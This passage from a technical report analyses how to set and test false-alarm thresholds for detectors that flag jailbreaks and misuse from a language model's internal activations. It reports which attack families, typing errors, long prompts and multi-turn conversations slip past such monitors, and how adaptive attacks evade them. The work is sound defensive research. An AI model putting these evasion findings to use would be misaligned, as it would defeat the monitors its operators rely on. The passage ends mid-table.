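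A more cautious threshold detects less misuse. In the earlier example of normally distributed scores, lowering the FPR from 0.1% to 0.05% reduces detection from 14% to 10%. A larger benign sample recovers most of this loss. With 100,000 prompts, the certified rank is 84, the average true FPR is 0.084%, and detection is about 13%.

The same effect made Gao's threshold for the high-stakes benchmark so conservative. The calibration set had 69 negative inputs, just above the minimum of 59 for a 5% FPR budget, so the certified threshold was the highest of the 69 scores. A threshold set this way has a true FPR of 1.4% on average.

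Each threshold carries its own 5% risk of exceeding the budget, so an operator who sets a new one every month from fresh data has up to a 46% chance of exceeding it in at least one month of the year, if the errors are independent. Comparing twenty probes on one calibration sample and keeping the most favourable also weakens the guarantee. A stricter $\delta$ for each threshold helps protect against both problems with little extra data, because the minimum sample size grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$.

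### When no threshold qualifies

Gao could not certify a threshold for ST-WebAgentBench from its 23 independent negative task templates. A threshold set at the highest negative score would have a 31% chance of an FPR above 5% and an 8.9% chance of one above 10%. Both probabilities exceed the 5% tolerance, so Gao set the threshold to infinity and the monitor never raised an alarm.

The resulting FPR of 0% gives no information about the monitor, and Gao reports it as an abstention instead of a success. The monitor ranked failures above successes fairly well, but there was too little evidence about the highest benign scores.

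Twenty-three negatives would have been enough for a looser guarantee, either a false-positive rate of at most 12.2% at 95% confidence or at most 10% at 90% confidence. The second needs only 22. Tong and colleagues advise users with small samples to raise either $\alpha$ or $\delta$. That is legitimate if the operator can accept the looser terms and chooses them before seeing test results. Gao had fixed the confidence level at 95% beforehand and kept to it.

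### Extrapolating beyond the sample

An operator with 10,000 benign prompts can't certify a false-positive budget of 0.01%. When the sample is far smaller than the budget requires, the guarantee is almost worthless. A threshold set at the highest of 10,000 benign scores meets a 0.001% budget with a probability of only 9.5%. *Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) shows that any method based only on ranks has this limitation. The paper studies classifiers that must almost never miss a positive case, which is the same problem with the two classes exchanged. Certifying such small budgets from the same sample requires an assumption about the shape of the tail of the benign score distribution.

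Extreme value theory supplies one. For many distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high cut-off $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If $K$ of the $m$ benign scores lie above $u$, then for $t > u$

$$P(S>t) \approx \frac{K}{m}\left(1+\xi\,\frac{t-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ measures how far the scores spread above the cut-off. The shape $\xi$ determines how the tail ends: at a finite maximum if $\xi<0$, with exponential decay if $\xi=0$, and more slowly if $\xi>0$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ gives the threshold

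$$T = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{K}{\alpha m}\right)^{\xi}-1\right],$$

which becomes $u+\sigma\log\frac{K}{\alpha m}$ when $\xi=0$.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 benign scores exceed $u=2.0$, the fitted scale is 0.5 and the budget is 0.01%. The threshold depends heavily on the shape estimate:

| Estimated shape $\xi$ | Threshold | True FPR if the shape is really 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 4.31 | 0.049% |
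| 0 | 5.11 | 0.010% |
| +0.1 | 6.31 | 0.0009% |

Ordinary sampling error in the shape parameter $\xi$ can move the false-alarm rate far from its target. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the standard error of $\xi$ for large samples as about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of exceedances. For 500 exceedances and a shape near 0, this is 0.045, so a 95% interval runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.09. With the scale held fixed, errors in this range can produce anywhere from a tenth to five times the intended false alarms. At the low end, the detector would also miss many attacks it could have caught.

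A high cut-off leaves few scores to fit, while a low one includes scores that don't follow the limiting distribution. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) describes this trade-off for rare financial losses. As a rule of thumb, Gruffaz and colleagues suggest using $K=\sqrt{m}$ exceedances from $m$ prompts. With 10,000 prompts, that leaves only 100 exceedances and gives a standard error of about 0.1. They consider direct estimates of a negative shape parameter unstable in small samples and use an alternative formula for the end of the tail. If they assume an exponential tail, they only have to estimate the scale. Their proof requires the tail to approach its limiting form quickly, which doesn't happen with log-normal scores, for example.

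Zhou's experiments on toxicity scores for text written by language models show several ways to get a misleading fit. These scores have much in common with probe outputs. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts and 100 exceedances, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the fitted shape parameter from 0.69 to 0.97, and a goodness-of-fit test detected no problem. With 30,000 prompts, the shape parameter was 0.907 without the added noise and 0.916 with it, so the apparent effect was almost entirely sampling error.

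The large values of $\xi$ were an artefact of toxicity probabilities clustering just below their upper limit of 1. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, the four models' estimates of $\xi$ at the 99th percentile lay between −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails. For a probe, this means fitting the tail to the raw score rather than its sigmoid. Even on the log-odds scale, the estimates varied a great deal as the cut-off changed, with standard deviations from 0.11 to 0.19. For a second kind of score with no upper limit, the test rejected the generalised Pareto distribution for every model. Zhou recommends at least 500 exceedances and a shape estimate that stays stable across neighbouring cut-offs.

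Tests on working detectors are encouraging at moderate budgets. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) used this method to set thresholds for an anomaly detector on seven public datasets, including some of network intrusions and medical images.

| Datasets | Realised FPR, 1% target | Realised FPR, 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Five with 3 to 16 features | 0.96% to 1.14% | 0.01% to 0.16% |
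| Satellite, 36 features | 1.78% | 0.38% |
| Optdigits, 64 features | 4.13% | 1.21% |

A separate calibration sample would probably have removed some of the overshoot on the last two datasets, because the thresholds came from scores on the detector's own training data. Asadi attributes the overshoot to the difficulty of modelling data with many features. The number of features matters less for a probe, which reduces thousands of activation entries to one score before anyone fits a tail. Asadi did not test budgets below one in $m$, where extrapolation is most tempting.

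A fitted tail can't account for a kind of benign prompt that the sample lacks. If one user in 20,000 is a toxicologist whose questions all score very high, a sample of 10,000 prompts may well include none of these questions, and the fit will describe only the tail of other users' scores. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore treats an extrapolated threshold as a fitted operating point without a certified false-alarm rate, and calls for validation on held-out data. Gao doesn't extrapolate. Berlin uses a straight line to extend the map from scores to FPRs below the range of the sample, but doesn't count the extension as statistical evidence.

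An extrapolated threshold is a reasonable provisional setting, especially when a second classifier checks the alarms. The operator can test it as benign data accumulate. If none of 29,956 new independent benign prompts raises an alarm, the FPR is below 0.01% with 95% confidence, however the threshold was chosen.

### Near-duplicates and repeated users

The sample sizes so far are counts of independent prompts. Real collections contain templates with small variations, automated requests, and long runs of messages from the same person. Suppose the 10,000 prompts in the worked example are 2,500 distinct prompts with four copies each. The four highest scores then belong to one prompt, and the fifth-highest is the second-highest of 2,500 independent values. A threshold set at that score has a 29% chance of exceeding the 0.1% budget, compared with 2.9% if all 10,000 prompts were independent. No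 rank could be certified, because 2,500 is below the minimum of 2,995 independent prompts.

Similar prompts cause a milder version of the problem. If each user contributes $b$ prompts, a standard approximation from survey statistics for the effective sample size is

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(b-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between false alarms on two prompts from the same user. With 500 users, 20 prompts each and a correlation of 0.3, the 10,000 prompts are worth about 1,500 independent ones. The correlation has to be measured near the threshold, where false alarms are scarce, so this figure is a warning sign more than a basis for a guarantee.

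A more rigorous approach is to treat each user as one unit and apply the order-statistic bound to the highest benign score from each of the 500 users. Setting the threshold at the second-highest of these maxima gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of benign users would trigger an alarm over a comparable set of 20 requests. Counting only independent units can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Gao's ST-WebAgentBench test set had 2,237 scored moments from 173 valid runs, but only 28 independent templates with negative outcomes.

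Deleting duplicates can make the estimated FPR too low. If one customer's automated template makes up 5% of benign traffic and scores above the threshold, it adds five percentage points to the request-level FPR, but a calibration set that contains the template only once will not reflect this increase. Duplicates should therefore keep their weight when the operator estimates the number of alarms, but should not count as extra evidence for a guarantee. Sampling from many users and many days reduces the conflict between these two aims.

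Copies of the same request can also appear in both the calibration and test data. In Gao's refusal-prediction benchmark, 207 of the 969 test requests also occurred in the official training data, and 52 of those were among the requests used to set the threshold. When Gao repeated the analysis on the other 762 requests, the joint monitor's realised FPR at the 10% budget was 7.2%, compared with 9.1% on the full test set, so the overlap had not lowered the measured FPR in this case.

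## Testing the threshold on real user traffic

The order-statistic guarantee applies only when calibration prompts come from the same distribution as future traffic. Researchers often calibrate on curated prompts, which were written or selected for a dataset. Tehabsim and colleagues took thresholds set this way, with a target false-positive rate of 5%, and applied them to real users' requests. The actual false-positive rate was above 10% in 15 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Correcting the thresholds reduced the false alarms, but the detectors then missed much of the misuse they had previously caught.

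### Detectors, models and data

The study compares four detectors that use a model's internal computations. The simplest is a linear probe. MTK, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, introduced, relies on a reference bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, MTK sorts the bank by distance from the new prompt's last-token activation and averages the ranks of the $k=10$ nearest benign prompts. If $m_j$ malicious prompts are closer than the $j$-th nearest benign one, the average rank is

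$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j .$$

The rank is 5.5 if the ten nearest prompts are all benign, and 9.5 if the four nearest are malicious and the next ten benign. An anomaly detector fitted to benign prompts then scores the sequence of ranks across layers. A high score means the sequence is unusual for a benign prompt, not necessarily that the prompt is close to malicious ones.

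*GradSafe* (2024) pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the model's loss, which describes how the loss would change with each parameter. The score is the gradient's average cosine similarity to a reference gradient from unsafe prompts. *HiddenDetect* (2025) compares last-token activations with a direction associated with refusals. It was designed for models that process both images and text, so Tehabsim and colleagues used a text-only version. As a baseline, they added windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable stretches of the prompt are and doesn't require access to the monitored model's activations.

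They ran all five on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B against twelve attack families. Some append strings of odd characters to a request, one translates the request into Zulu, and others have a language model rewrite the request until the attack succeeds.

The curated threshold came from 200 Dolly prompts, and the real-user threshold came from about 1,000 benign ToxicChat prompts. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *ToxicChat* from queries to an open-source chatbot because earlier toxicity benchmarks mostly used social media posts. The realised FPR was measured on another 500 ToxicChat prompts and 500 WildChat prompts.

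### False alarms at the curated threshold

On data like its calibration set, MTK's threshold worked as intended. The FPR on held-out Dolly prompts was close to 5%, and on Llama-2 the detector caught 39 of 42 prompts from nanoGCG, an attack that optimises a string appended to the request. This 93% is close to the 95% that Zhang and colleagues had reported. On ToxicChat, the same thresholds gave these false-positive rates:

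| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

An operator who planned for 50,000 false alarms per million benign requests would get between 116,000 and 272,000 on MTK. Results on WildChat were similar. The false positive rate was above 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations, and between 15.2% and 25.6% for the linear probe. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so a few mislabelled attacks can't explain the excess.

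With only 200 calibration prompts, some overshoot is bound to happen by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if Dolly and ToxicChat prompts came from the same distribution, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the realised FPR would be about 9%. In the table, 16 of the 20 rates exceed this limit, and most cases stayed above it after a correction for multiple comparisons. They also set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples of the same size as the Dolly sample, and the FPR was still lower than with the Dolly threshold. The source of the prompts therefore explains the gap better than their number. As Gao points out, more calibration data can help certify a threshold but can't make the calibration distribution match deployment.

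Part of the reason is probably that Dolly also supplied 300 of the benign prompts in MTK's reference bank, which Tehabsim and colleagues also used to train the linear probe. They removed exact overlaps, but new Dolly prompts still resemble the benign examples the detectors already use. Dolly prompts therefore score lower than real users' prompts, which puts the threshold too low. This resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no reference bank and also had an FPR between 12% and 17%. Real users' prompts probably contain more unusual text than curated instructions do.

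Curated prompts don't always score lower than other benign text. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a detector that reads hidden states and had to keep its FPR at or below 0.1% on validation data. With one Gemma model, its FPR on text in the test set was 6%, and most of the false alarms came from Dolly and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The realised FPR depends on how the calibration prompts differ from the prompts the detector later receives.

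*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports the most extreme mismatch, although its detector scores whole conversations and isn't presented as an activation probe. A threshold set on the CoSafe benchmark flagged all 120 ordinary ShareGPT conversations in a sample. The same detector flagged none of about 1,000 when its threshold came from a different benchmark.

Low false-positive rates on curated data are weak evidence about deployment. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports average false-positive rates of 0.04% and 0.01% for a response-checking probe on two models. The five benign test sets were Dolly, two sets of math problems, one of programming exercises and one of science questions. Those rates may well be accurate for such prompts, but none of the five sets is a sample of chatbot traffic.

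### Differences between collections of real prompts

Thresholds moved between ToxicChat and WildChat held up better than thresholds from Dolly, but they didn't transfer exactly. A larger test also found large differences between two collections of real prompts. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds for seven monitors, including two activation probes on Gemma-4-31B, to flag 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts. These thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. Conversely, thresholds that flagged 1% of LMSYS prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat prompts. With 10,000 calibration prompts, sampling error is far too small to explain these differences.

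The two pools differ in ways that have little to do with misuse. After filtering, 46% of the WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts. Also, 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained markers for redacted personal information. Karne didn't isolate the effect of either difference.

The choice of pool also changes how many harmful requests the detector misses. Karne tested 344 harmful requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. The linear probe missed 270 of them with its threshold set on WildChat and 326 with its threshold set on LMSYS. An operator with access to its own traffic should therefore calibrate on it and treat any public collection as a temporary substitute.

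### Detection after correcting the threshold

When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on ToxicChat, MTK's realised FPR on held-out ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. Detection fell sharply. For the linear probe, the averages over the twelve attack families were:

| Underlying model | Dolly threshold, 5% budget | ToxicChat threshold, 5% budget | ToxicChat threshold, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
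| Llama-2 | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The probe and the attacks are the same in every column. The 95.4% detection rate on Llama-2 was not achieved at a 5% FPR on real traffic, because the threshold that produced it flagged 19.8% of benign ToxicChat prompts. Correcting the threshold for MTK on the same model lowered average detection from 96.5% to 57.0%, and the number of nanoGCG prompts caught from 39 to 18 out of 42. HiddenDetect on Mistral was the exception, because its Dolly threshold had been too high for ToxicChat. The correction raised its detection, but only from 3.7% to 9.4%.

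At a 1% FPR budget, the linear probe on Llama-3 had the best average detection rate of any internal detector on any model, 41.6%. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but detected only 17.4%. These figures are somewhat noisy, since 1% of the 500 test prompts is five prompts. The realised FPRs ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%, and the best probe's was 0.4%, so it might have detected a little more at exactly 1%. Zhang and colleagues report a similar decline for a single attack family, where MTK's detection rate fell from 93% at a 5% FPR to 19% at 0.1%.

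The averages weight each family equally, whatever its size. Three of the twelve families are versions of PAP, an attack that rewrites requests persuasively. Together these three contain 100 prompts, while most other families have 500 each. The averages are useful for comparing thresholds but don't estimate the share of attacks that a deployed detector would catch.

### High AUROC with almost no detection

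Averages also hide families that a detector misses almost entirely. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% budget. In the best-documented case, the appended-string attack SAA on Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but detected 11.4% of the prompts at the ToxicChat threshold.

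An AUROC of 0.942 would ordinarily suggest much better detection. If benign and harmful scores were both normal with the same standard deviation, this AUROC would place their means

$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.942) \approx 2.22$$

standard deviations apart, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The threshold for a 5% FPR lies 1.645 standard deviations above the benign mean, so the detector would catch $\Phi(2.22-1.645) \approx 72\%$ of the attacks.

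The actual scores are much more tightly clustered than the two normal distributions imply. AUROC equals one minus the average share of benign prompts that score above a harmful prompt. For SAA on Llama-2, that average share is 5.8%. If every SAA prompt had the same score, with 5.8% of benign prompts above it, the detector would catch none of the SAA prompts at FPRs below 5.8% and all of them at FPRs above it. The measured detection rate is close to this pattern, jumping to 100% between FPRs of 5.4% and 7.6%, whereas the two normal distributions would predict a rise from 73% to 79%.

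Those two FPRs correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms among 500 benign test prompts. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the true FPR of a threshold set for 5% has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so another calibration sample could easily have produced a very different detection rate. MTK missed nearly everything on Llama-3, and that result was more stable.

If a detector catches no attacks at an FPR of $\alpha$, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of benign prompts score as high as every attack, so its AUROC can't exceed $1-\alpha$. At a 1% FPR, only an AUROC above 0.99 guarantees that the detector catches any attacks.

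The published SAA prompts may cluster because they all make the same underlying request and differ mainly in the added string. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a set of 850 different harmful requests with the same construction. MTK detected 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, so the misses aren't due to one unusual request. Without the added string, detection rose to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3, which shows that the string prevents MTK from detecting requests it would otherwise catch on those models. On Vicuna, detection rose only to 6.7%.

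The ranks help explain the miss. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, fewer malicious reference prompts rank ahead of the nearest benign neighbours for SAA prompts than for ordinary benign prompts. By this measure SAA prompts look more benign than ordinary benign prompts, and MTK can flag them only because their sequence of ranks is unusual. On Mistral the pattern is reversed, and MTK with its published settings detected every SAA prompt.

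MTK misses attacks because its threshold is badly placed, whereas HiddenDetect on Llama-3 ranks most SAA attacks below benign prompts. Its AUROC for SAA there was 0.090, so a benign prompt scored higher than an attack 91% of the time. Any threshold low enough to catch most of these attacks would flag nearly all benign traffic.

When Tehabsim and colleagues left SAA out, nine of the 16 combinations still had a family that was poorly detected even though it had a high AUROC. Translation into Zulu accounted for eight of the nine. On Mistral, MTK caught only 10.8% of AutoDAN prompts, which use evolved jailbreak templates, despite an AUROC of 0.925.

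Windowed perplexity detected every SAA prompt on three of the four models at a 1% FPR, because the added strings are highly improbable text. It did poorly on fluent attacks, and its detection rate averaged only 8.5% to 17.1% over the twelve families. It could still be worth running alongside a probe. Setting each threshold for a 0.5% FPR would keep the combined FPR within 1%, though the probe would then detect less than it does at a 1% FPR.

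### Changing the reference data

The scores also depend on data the operator chooses. A linear probe depends on its training examples, GradSafe on its reference gradients and MTK on its reference bank. Zhang and colleagues tried different sources for MTK's bank and obtained a mean AUROC of 0.880 with a standard deviation of 0.034, which they took as evidence of consistent performance. Tehabsim and colleagues found much larger changes when they looked at detection by family.

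MTK's average AUROC changed little across 50 random seeds, each of which determines the reference bank, the sample of attack prompts and the anomaly detector. However, its detection rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. The range was the same when only the bank was redrawn. In every draw, MTK missed more than 80% of the prompts in at least one family with 50 or more prompts. The seeds in MTK's published configuration ranked first by average AUROC on three models and second on Llama-2, so results from a typical draw would be somewhat worse. The bank isn't always the main source of variation, because differences between banks were not consistently larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts.

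A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that the bank matters. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. In both cases they refitted the anomaly detector and reset the threshold for a 5% budget. Each figure is the average detection rate over three banks:

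| Model | SAA, ordinary replacements | SAA, SAA-like replacements | Other eleven families, ordinary replacements | Other eleven families, SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, complete coverage of SAA came with a drop of six or seven percentage points in average detection of the other families. On Llama-2 there was no such drop compared with the control. On Mistral, the change didn't improve SAA detection, and it reduced detection of the other families by more than three quarters. The Mistral result may be partly due to a quirk in the published code, which compares new prompts with reference prompts from a neighbouring layer instead of the same one. Tehabsim and colleagues kept this quirk.

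A few bad reference prompts can affect the ranking. The pool of malicious prompts contained three formatting artefacts that often ranked close to SAA attacks on Llama-2. Across the 50 draws, AUROC for SAA rose with the number of artefacts in the bank (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing the artefacts with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC, but the artefacts contributed little to the low detection rate at the 5% budget.

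Adding examples of a newly discovered attack to the reference or training data changes benign scores as well as harmful ones, so the operator has to set the threshold again and retest every attack family, including the ones the detector already caught.

### Limits of the evidence

ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate an operator's traffic, and WildChat's benign labels come from an automatic process. The gap might be smaller or larger for a coding assistant or a medical service. The underlying models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger models, although Karne also found inexact transfer at 31 billion.

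The comparison doesn't establish which detector is best. Tehabsim and colleagues used an adapted form of HiddenDetect on all four models, and they ran GradSafe in its official configuration only on Llama-2 and had to transfer it to the other three. The linear probe is the closest of the four detectors to those that AI companies deploy, but they trained it on only 1,600 prompts. A probe trained on many more attack families might lose less detection at a strict threshold.

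The attackers in the study used published prompts and didn't adapt them to the detector. Zhang and colleagues did test adaptive attacks, which optimise a prompt both to jailbreak the model and to avoid detection. On Llama-2, such an attack reduced HiddenDetect's detection rate to 4%, while MTK still caught 76% of the prompts designed to evade it. They report setting the thresholds for this comparison on 200 benign prompts from Dolly. Since an MTK threshold set on Dolly flagged 23.6% of ToxicChat prompts on the same model, MTK could be considerably less resistant to adaptive attacks at a realistic FPR.

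Finally, the detection rates include attack prompts that the model would not have answered harmfully. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 responses that an automatic judge had labelled harmful and, by a stricter standard, found actionable harm in only three. In Karne's tests, with a 1% threshold set on WildChat, the linear probe caught 67% of the indirectly worded harmful requests that Gemma refused, but only 21% of those it answered.

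## Testing the threshold on unfamiliar attacks and input formats

Calibrating the threshold on an operator's own traffic covers the requests that users already send, but not new jailbreaks or a product change that lets users paste in whole code repositories. To estimate how well the threshold will work after such changes, the operator can keep one kind of data out of every stage of development and then test on it.

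### Designing the test

A random split doesn't achieve this, because the test prompts then come from the same datasets as the training prompts. In a leave-one-out test, the tester divides the data into groups, such as source datasets, attack families or input formats, and repeats three steps for each group:

1. Train the probe, choose its layer and set its threshold using only the other groups.
2. Score the withheld group and record the FPR and detection rate at the frozen threshold.
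3. Set a new threshold for the same false-positive budget on half of the group's benign prompts, and record both rates on the rest of the group.

Let $d_0$ be the detection rate on familiar data, $d_{\text{frozen}}$ the rate from step 2 and $d_{\text{reset}}$ the rate from step 3. Then

$$d_0 - d_{\text{frozen}} = (d_0 - d_{\text{reset}}) + (d_{\text{reset}} - d_{\text{frozen}}).$$

The first bracket is lost separation, which no threshold can recover at that budget. The second is the effect of a misplaced threshold.

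Suppose benign scores have mean 0, harmful scores have mean 3, and both are normal with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 gives a 1% false positive rate (FPR) and catches 75% of harmful requests. A new input format lowers the benign mean to −1 and the harmful mean to 1.5. If the threshold stays at 2.326, detection falls to 20% and the FPR to 0.04%. Lowering the threshold to 1.326 restores the 1% FPR and raises detection to 57%. Of the 55 percentage points of detection lost, the misplaced threshold accounts for about 37 and the smaller gap between benign and harmful scores for about 18.

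The second bracket is negative when the frozen threshold is too low for the new data. The detector then catches more misuse at the frozen threshold than at the new one, but only because it exceeds its false-positive budget.

Many studies skip the split in step 3 and report results at the threshold that performs best on the whole test set, often labeled "oracle". These results are an upper limit on what recalibration could achieve.

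A test on a new format also needs both benign and harmful prompts in that format. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) show why in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, using three simple encodings, two of which shift letters along the alphabet. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, their detector's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89. A measure of how varied a prompt's characters are, computed without a language model, scored at least 0.997 on the same comparison. When they encoded both classes, the detector's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which shows that the first test had measured only whether the detector could recognise an encoded prompt.

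### Withholding a whole dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied the leave-one-out design to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 harmful and benign prompts. Two of the datasets used identical instructions, so Fomin withheld them together, which left 17 groups. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when each test dataset was new to the probe. On three other models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

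The probe can score well on familiar datasets partly by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. Six of the 17 groups contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so identifying the dataset often reveals the label. A separate classifier trained on the same activations identified the correct dataset 89% of the time.

Fomin also reports results at a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the sigmoid output. The FPR on withheld benign datasets was 0.4% on Dolly, 7.6% on a collection of ranked prompts, and 17.4% on Enron emails. The detection rate varied even more, from 42.8% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 98.9% on InjecAgent, which hides instructions in tool outputs. On the smallest of the four models, the detection rate on InjecAgent was 0%.

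Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced the overall false positive rate from 6.8% to 3.7%, but it also reduced jailbreak detection from 71.2% to 59.5%. An operator who needs a false positive rate of 1% would therefore have to accept even lower detection.

The AUROC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, so it reflects differences in score levels between probes as well as how well each one separates the classes. If one probe gives all its withheld prompts unusually high scores, the pooled AUROC can fall even when that probe ranks its own prompts well. AUROC can't be computed on a dataset with only one class, so the tester has to pair such a dataset with withheld data from the other class.

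A later experiment on a similar probe comes closer to distinguishing the two effects. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) set a new threshold for a 1% FPR in each of seven withheld groups that contained both classes. Detection averaged 38.9%, compared with 97.4% on familiar datasets. The two figures cover different mixtures of data, but the gap is so large that lost separation between the classes must explain most of it.

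### Typing errors

Ordinary typing mistakes can also make an input format unfamiliar. In the same paper, David and colleagues at the security company Zenity trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the user's message, using prompts from 29 datasets. To test the effect of typing mistakes, they made about three small edits to each test prompt, such as changing a letter in the last word or replacing a question mark with a full stop.

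| Test prompts | AUROC | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9980 | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| With typing errors | 0.9925 | 85.4% | 96.7% |

The small drop in AUROC means that the share of harmful-benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.20% to 0.75%. The extra errors matter most at a strict threshold, where the miss rate rose from 2.6% to 14.6%.

The 85.4% detection rate appears to use a threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on the edited prompts. If so, the whole 12-point drop occurs because the detector separates misuse from benign prompts less well, which fits the paper's conclusion that recalibration alone can't restore the original operating point. The paper doesn't report the detection rate at the threshold chosen on clean prompts, so an operator who kept that threshold might see a larger or smaller loss.

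Detection falls because the probe reads only the last token. A wrong letter rotates the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average, and the effect falls below 15% of that within about ten tokens, so the probe is vulnerable to errors near the end of the message. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network at the same token didn't help, and detection still fell by 12.5 points. Probes that combined all tokens lost at most half a point.

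Results for one kind of error may not carry over to another. A probe that applied a small neural network to each token and averaged the results had been the most robust to errors near the end, but it lost 16.8 points when David and colleagues put a typo in every second word. An attention probe lost 3.8 points on the same test. David and colleagues use these edits as a stress test, and they don't claim that the edits match how often real users make these mistakes.

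### Long prompts and conversations

Kramár and colleagues tested each probe on several formats using a single threshold. They chose that threshold by minimising weighted error on validation data that contained only short ordinary prompts and short cyberattack requests, so long prompts, multi-turn conversations and benign cybersecurity questions did not influence it. The ordinary prompts in the test set were all coding prompts, which the validation set excluded.

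To build the long prompts, they added code repositories to short requests until the ordinary ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The multi-turn attacks were synthetic conversations that began harmlessly and became malicious over several turns. These are the error rates for some of the probes:

| Probe | FPR, short ordinary | FPR, long ordinary | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks |
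|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Attention, with highest token scores at test time | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Selected probe (attention within sliding windows) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |

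On long prompts, the attention probe raised no false alarms but missed 88% of attacks, which suggests that its threshold was too high for prompts of that length. Its highest-score variant caught every attack but flagged 44% of ordinary prompts, so its threshold was too low. Threshold placement could explain most of either failure, but Kramár and colleagues report neither AUROC nor the best threshold for each format, so how much it explains is unknown.

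The problem with multi-turn conversations looks more like weaker separation between attacks and benign content. For the selected probe, the miss rate rose from 8.6% on short attacks to 26.3% on multi-turn ones, while the FPR on benign cybersecurity content rose from 6.7% to 11.5%. When both error rates rise, no threshold can restore the original operating point, because moving it to reduce one rate would increase the other. The increase in FPR could be due to chance, though, because the reported percentages imply only 61 benign conversations, seven of which raised an alarm.

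### Rewording and translation

Luo and colleagues explicitly compared a frozen threshold with the best one. Their detector inserts three learned vectors near the start of the prompt and measures how strongly the model's last token attends to them. A set of decision trees turns those measurements into a score. Luo and colleagues trained the detector on 2,000 prompts from a single dataset, BeaverTails, and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B.

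The performance measure was F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are real. The frozen threshold was 0.5, and the new one was set using a labelled sample of the test data.

| Test data | AUROC | F1, frozen threshold | F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
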